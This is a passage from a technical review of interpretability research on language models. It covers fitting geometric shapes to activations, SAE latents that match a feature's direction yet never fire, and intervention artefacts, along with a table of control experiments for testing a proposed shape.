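The most likely answer moved through neighbouring values in order along the curve, but often jumped along the straight line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a model predicting numbers from a distribution.

These results are stronger evidence for the order of the values than for the curvature between them. On a ring of radius 1, a straight line from Tuesday to Friday passes within 0.22 of the centre, far from every day. A path made of straight segments through Wednesday and Thursday would stay at least 0.90 from the centre. That path would probably produce the same orderly sequence of answers, even if nothing meaningful lay between the days. Comparing the smooth curve with this segmented path would be a much stricter test of continuity.

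Wurgaft and colleagues also tested a shape that the model could not have memorized in training. They assigned arbitrary words to a five-by-five grid and gave the model long random walks through it. Moving an activation along one direction of the fitted surface changed the predicted row but not the column, and moving it along the other changed the column but not the row. This supports the two-dimensional arrangement, but the researchers again supplied the grid coordinates when they fitted the surface.

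### Comparing rival shapes without a gate

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Happens*, turned the choice of shape into a competition. Their method uses labels, such as the dates in a set of sentences, and has no latents or gate. For each candidate shape, the researchers calculate how far apart any two labels would be. On a circle, for example, 31 December would be next to 1 January, and on a line the two would be at opposite ends. They then look for a linear projection W of the activations x into three dimensions that reproduces these distances d. Its error on examples not used for the fit is called stress:

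S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

where both sums run over all pairs of examples, and lower stress means a better fit. The seven candidates included lines, semicircles, circles and separate clusters, some with logarithmic spacing.

In the three main language models tested, a circle fitted calendar dates best and a logarithmic line fitted durations best. The best fit for dates changed to separate clusters when the same sentences ended with a question about who did something in a certain season. An SAE's selection rule cannot explain these differences, since the method doesn't use an SAE.

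The researchers checked for overfitting by shuffling the labels. In Qwen2.5-3B, this raised the stress for a circle of dates from about 0.05 to 0.43. This shows that the activations contain information about dates, but the control is less informative for small sets of categories. Seven equally distant points in six dimensions can be projected onto a circle in any order, so the method could find a perfect ring of seven unrelated categories. Shuffling labels between examples breaks up the categories, so this control would not reveal the problem. A better control would keep the categories but rename them consistently, for example by labelling every Monday as Thursday.

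Several shapes can also be correct at once. Gurnee and colleagues could predict the character count from a single straight direction with an R² of 0.985, although the count lies on a curve in six dimensions. Tiblias and colleagues found that different shapes often had close scores. When a label had only two values, such as warm and cold months, every shape could fit, and a logarithmic semicircle scored highest in two of the three models.

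They then added noise to the date tokens in Llama-3.2-3B. Noise in as few as two of the dimensions they had found lowered the model's accuracy, while noise in a random subspace had no detectable effect below 100 dimensions. This comparison is fair only if both kinds of noise change the activation by the same amount. The published formula maps the noise back through the inverse of W, which can stretch it, so the noise in the random subspace would need to be as large as the stretched noise.

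As with GPT-2, a clear shape did not guarantee accurate answers. Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B had well-ordered shapes but answered only about 29% of the questions correctly, below the 33% expected from picking one of the three names at random. Across the tasks of three Llama models that performed above chance, a better fit correlated with higher accuracy (at about 0.5), but this does not show that the shape caused the higher accuracy.

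### Accurate latents that never fire

An SAE latent can also match a feature's direction almost perfectly but do nothing when the feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) studied this in a small artificial model that compressed 32 features into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained two TopK SAEs on the model, a good one with four active latents and a deliberately poor one with 13. For each feature, Bal found the latent with the most similar direction, presented the feature alone, and set that latent to zero.

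In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents had no effect because they never fired. That is 77% of all 22 features, but the abstract describes it as 77% of the features that passed a similarity threshold of 0.90. Only about 11% of the features passed that threshold, and Bal identifies just one of the 17 as having passed. In a later run, 18 features passed, and 3 of them (17%) had latents that never fired. In the good SAE, 2 of 22 (9%) had latents that never fired. The share of features that passed rose from about 11% to 18 of 22 between runs, which shows how much these rates depend on a single training run.

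The two cases in the good SAE arose because the artificial model represented some features as opposite directions on one line, and the SAE used one latent for each such line. Since latents cannot be negative, this latent fired for one feature and stayed off for the other. Bal's similarity score ignored the sign, so it counted both features as recovered. A score that respected the sign would have counted the second feature as missed. Forcing the latent to a negative value brought back the missing feature, with an effect 203 or 310 times as large as on the other features. The direction could therefore be used to steer the model, but not to detect the missing feature.

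Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, lowering the similarity threshold to 0.5. Only seven concepts had a latent that passed, and one of those latents never fired. With so few cases, the true rate of matched latents that never fire could be anywhere from below 1% to 58%. Removing a matched latent typically affected words for its own concept only 1.6 times as much as words for the other concepts. One latent was the closest match for eight different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. These results are a reason for caution about matching latents by direction alone, but they come from one layer of one small model and do not show how common the problem is.

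### When an intervention creates its own effect

An intervention can also change the output through a route that the model does not normally use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a small network. Suppose that it copies its input x to units 1 and 3, that unit 2 is always 0, and that the output is

2h₂ + h₃

where h₂ and h₃ are the values of units 2 and 3. Unit 1 has no effect on the output. With x = 1, the units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. With x = 3, they are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3.

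Suppose we replace the first input's component along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2 with the second input's component. The units become (2, 1, 1) and the output becomes 3, as if x had changed. This happens because the replacement switches on unit 2, which is never active normally. The result could be mistaken for evidence that the network stores x along this direction and uses it.

Replacing the full values of units 1 and 2 exposes the problem. They become (3, 0), so unit 2 stays off and the output remains 1. Another check is to remove the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, which leaves only unit 2. Replacing unit 2 does nothing because it is 0 for both inputs.

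The same pattern can occur in a language model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case from Makelov and colleagues in which changing one direction in a component reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while replacing the whole component increased it by 8%. It also notes that such a change need not be unusually large, so checking its size cannot rule the problem out. Wu and colleagues have replied that these effects can still be meaningful. This concern largely does not apply to Engels and colleagues' interventions on the day circle, because in early layers their effects were close to those of replacing the whole layer.

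### Comparison interventions for a proposed shape

If intervening on a subspace changes the model's behaviour, that subspace can affect the output, but several shapes within it may explain the result equally well. For example, if researchers move activations only between the seven days of the week, a ring, a heptagon and seven spokes all predict the same results. The most useful interventions move activations to places where the possible explanations predict different results.

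| Rival explanation | Comparison | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Any change of this size would have the effect | An equally large change in a random subspace with the same number of dimensions | A much weaker effect |
| The change activates an unused route | Replace the whole component; remove the part that cannot affect the output | A similar effect each time |
| The order of the values is arbitrary | Refit the shape with the categories consistently renamed | A worse fit and a weaker effect |
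| The values are separate points | Compare the smooth curve with straight segments between neighbours | Better intermediate outputs on the curve |
| The latents mark natural divisions | Move equally far within one latent's range and across its edge | No extra change at the edge |

These comparisons matter more when researchers have more freedom in choosing the shape. Wurgaft and colleagues note that if researchers allow arbitrarily complex descriptions of an activation, some will appear to work without revealing anything about the model. They suggest fitting shapes only to activations that occur naturally. This excludes many contrived descriptions but doesn't determine whether, for example, the shape is a smooth ring or seven spokes.

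Character counting is a good case for testing divisions between latents. In the "aluminum" example, the word fits if the count is 40 or less, so the model's prediction should change just above 40. With 60-character lines, it should change just above 50. Claude 3.5 Haiku adapted to every width Gurnee and colleagues tested, from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. The count at which it starts a new line therefore depends on the line width and the next word, while the ten latents keep roughly the same ranges. Repeating the count replacement at several widths would show whether the edges of those ranges also affect the prediction.
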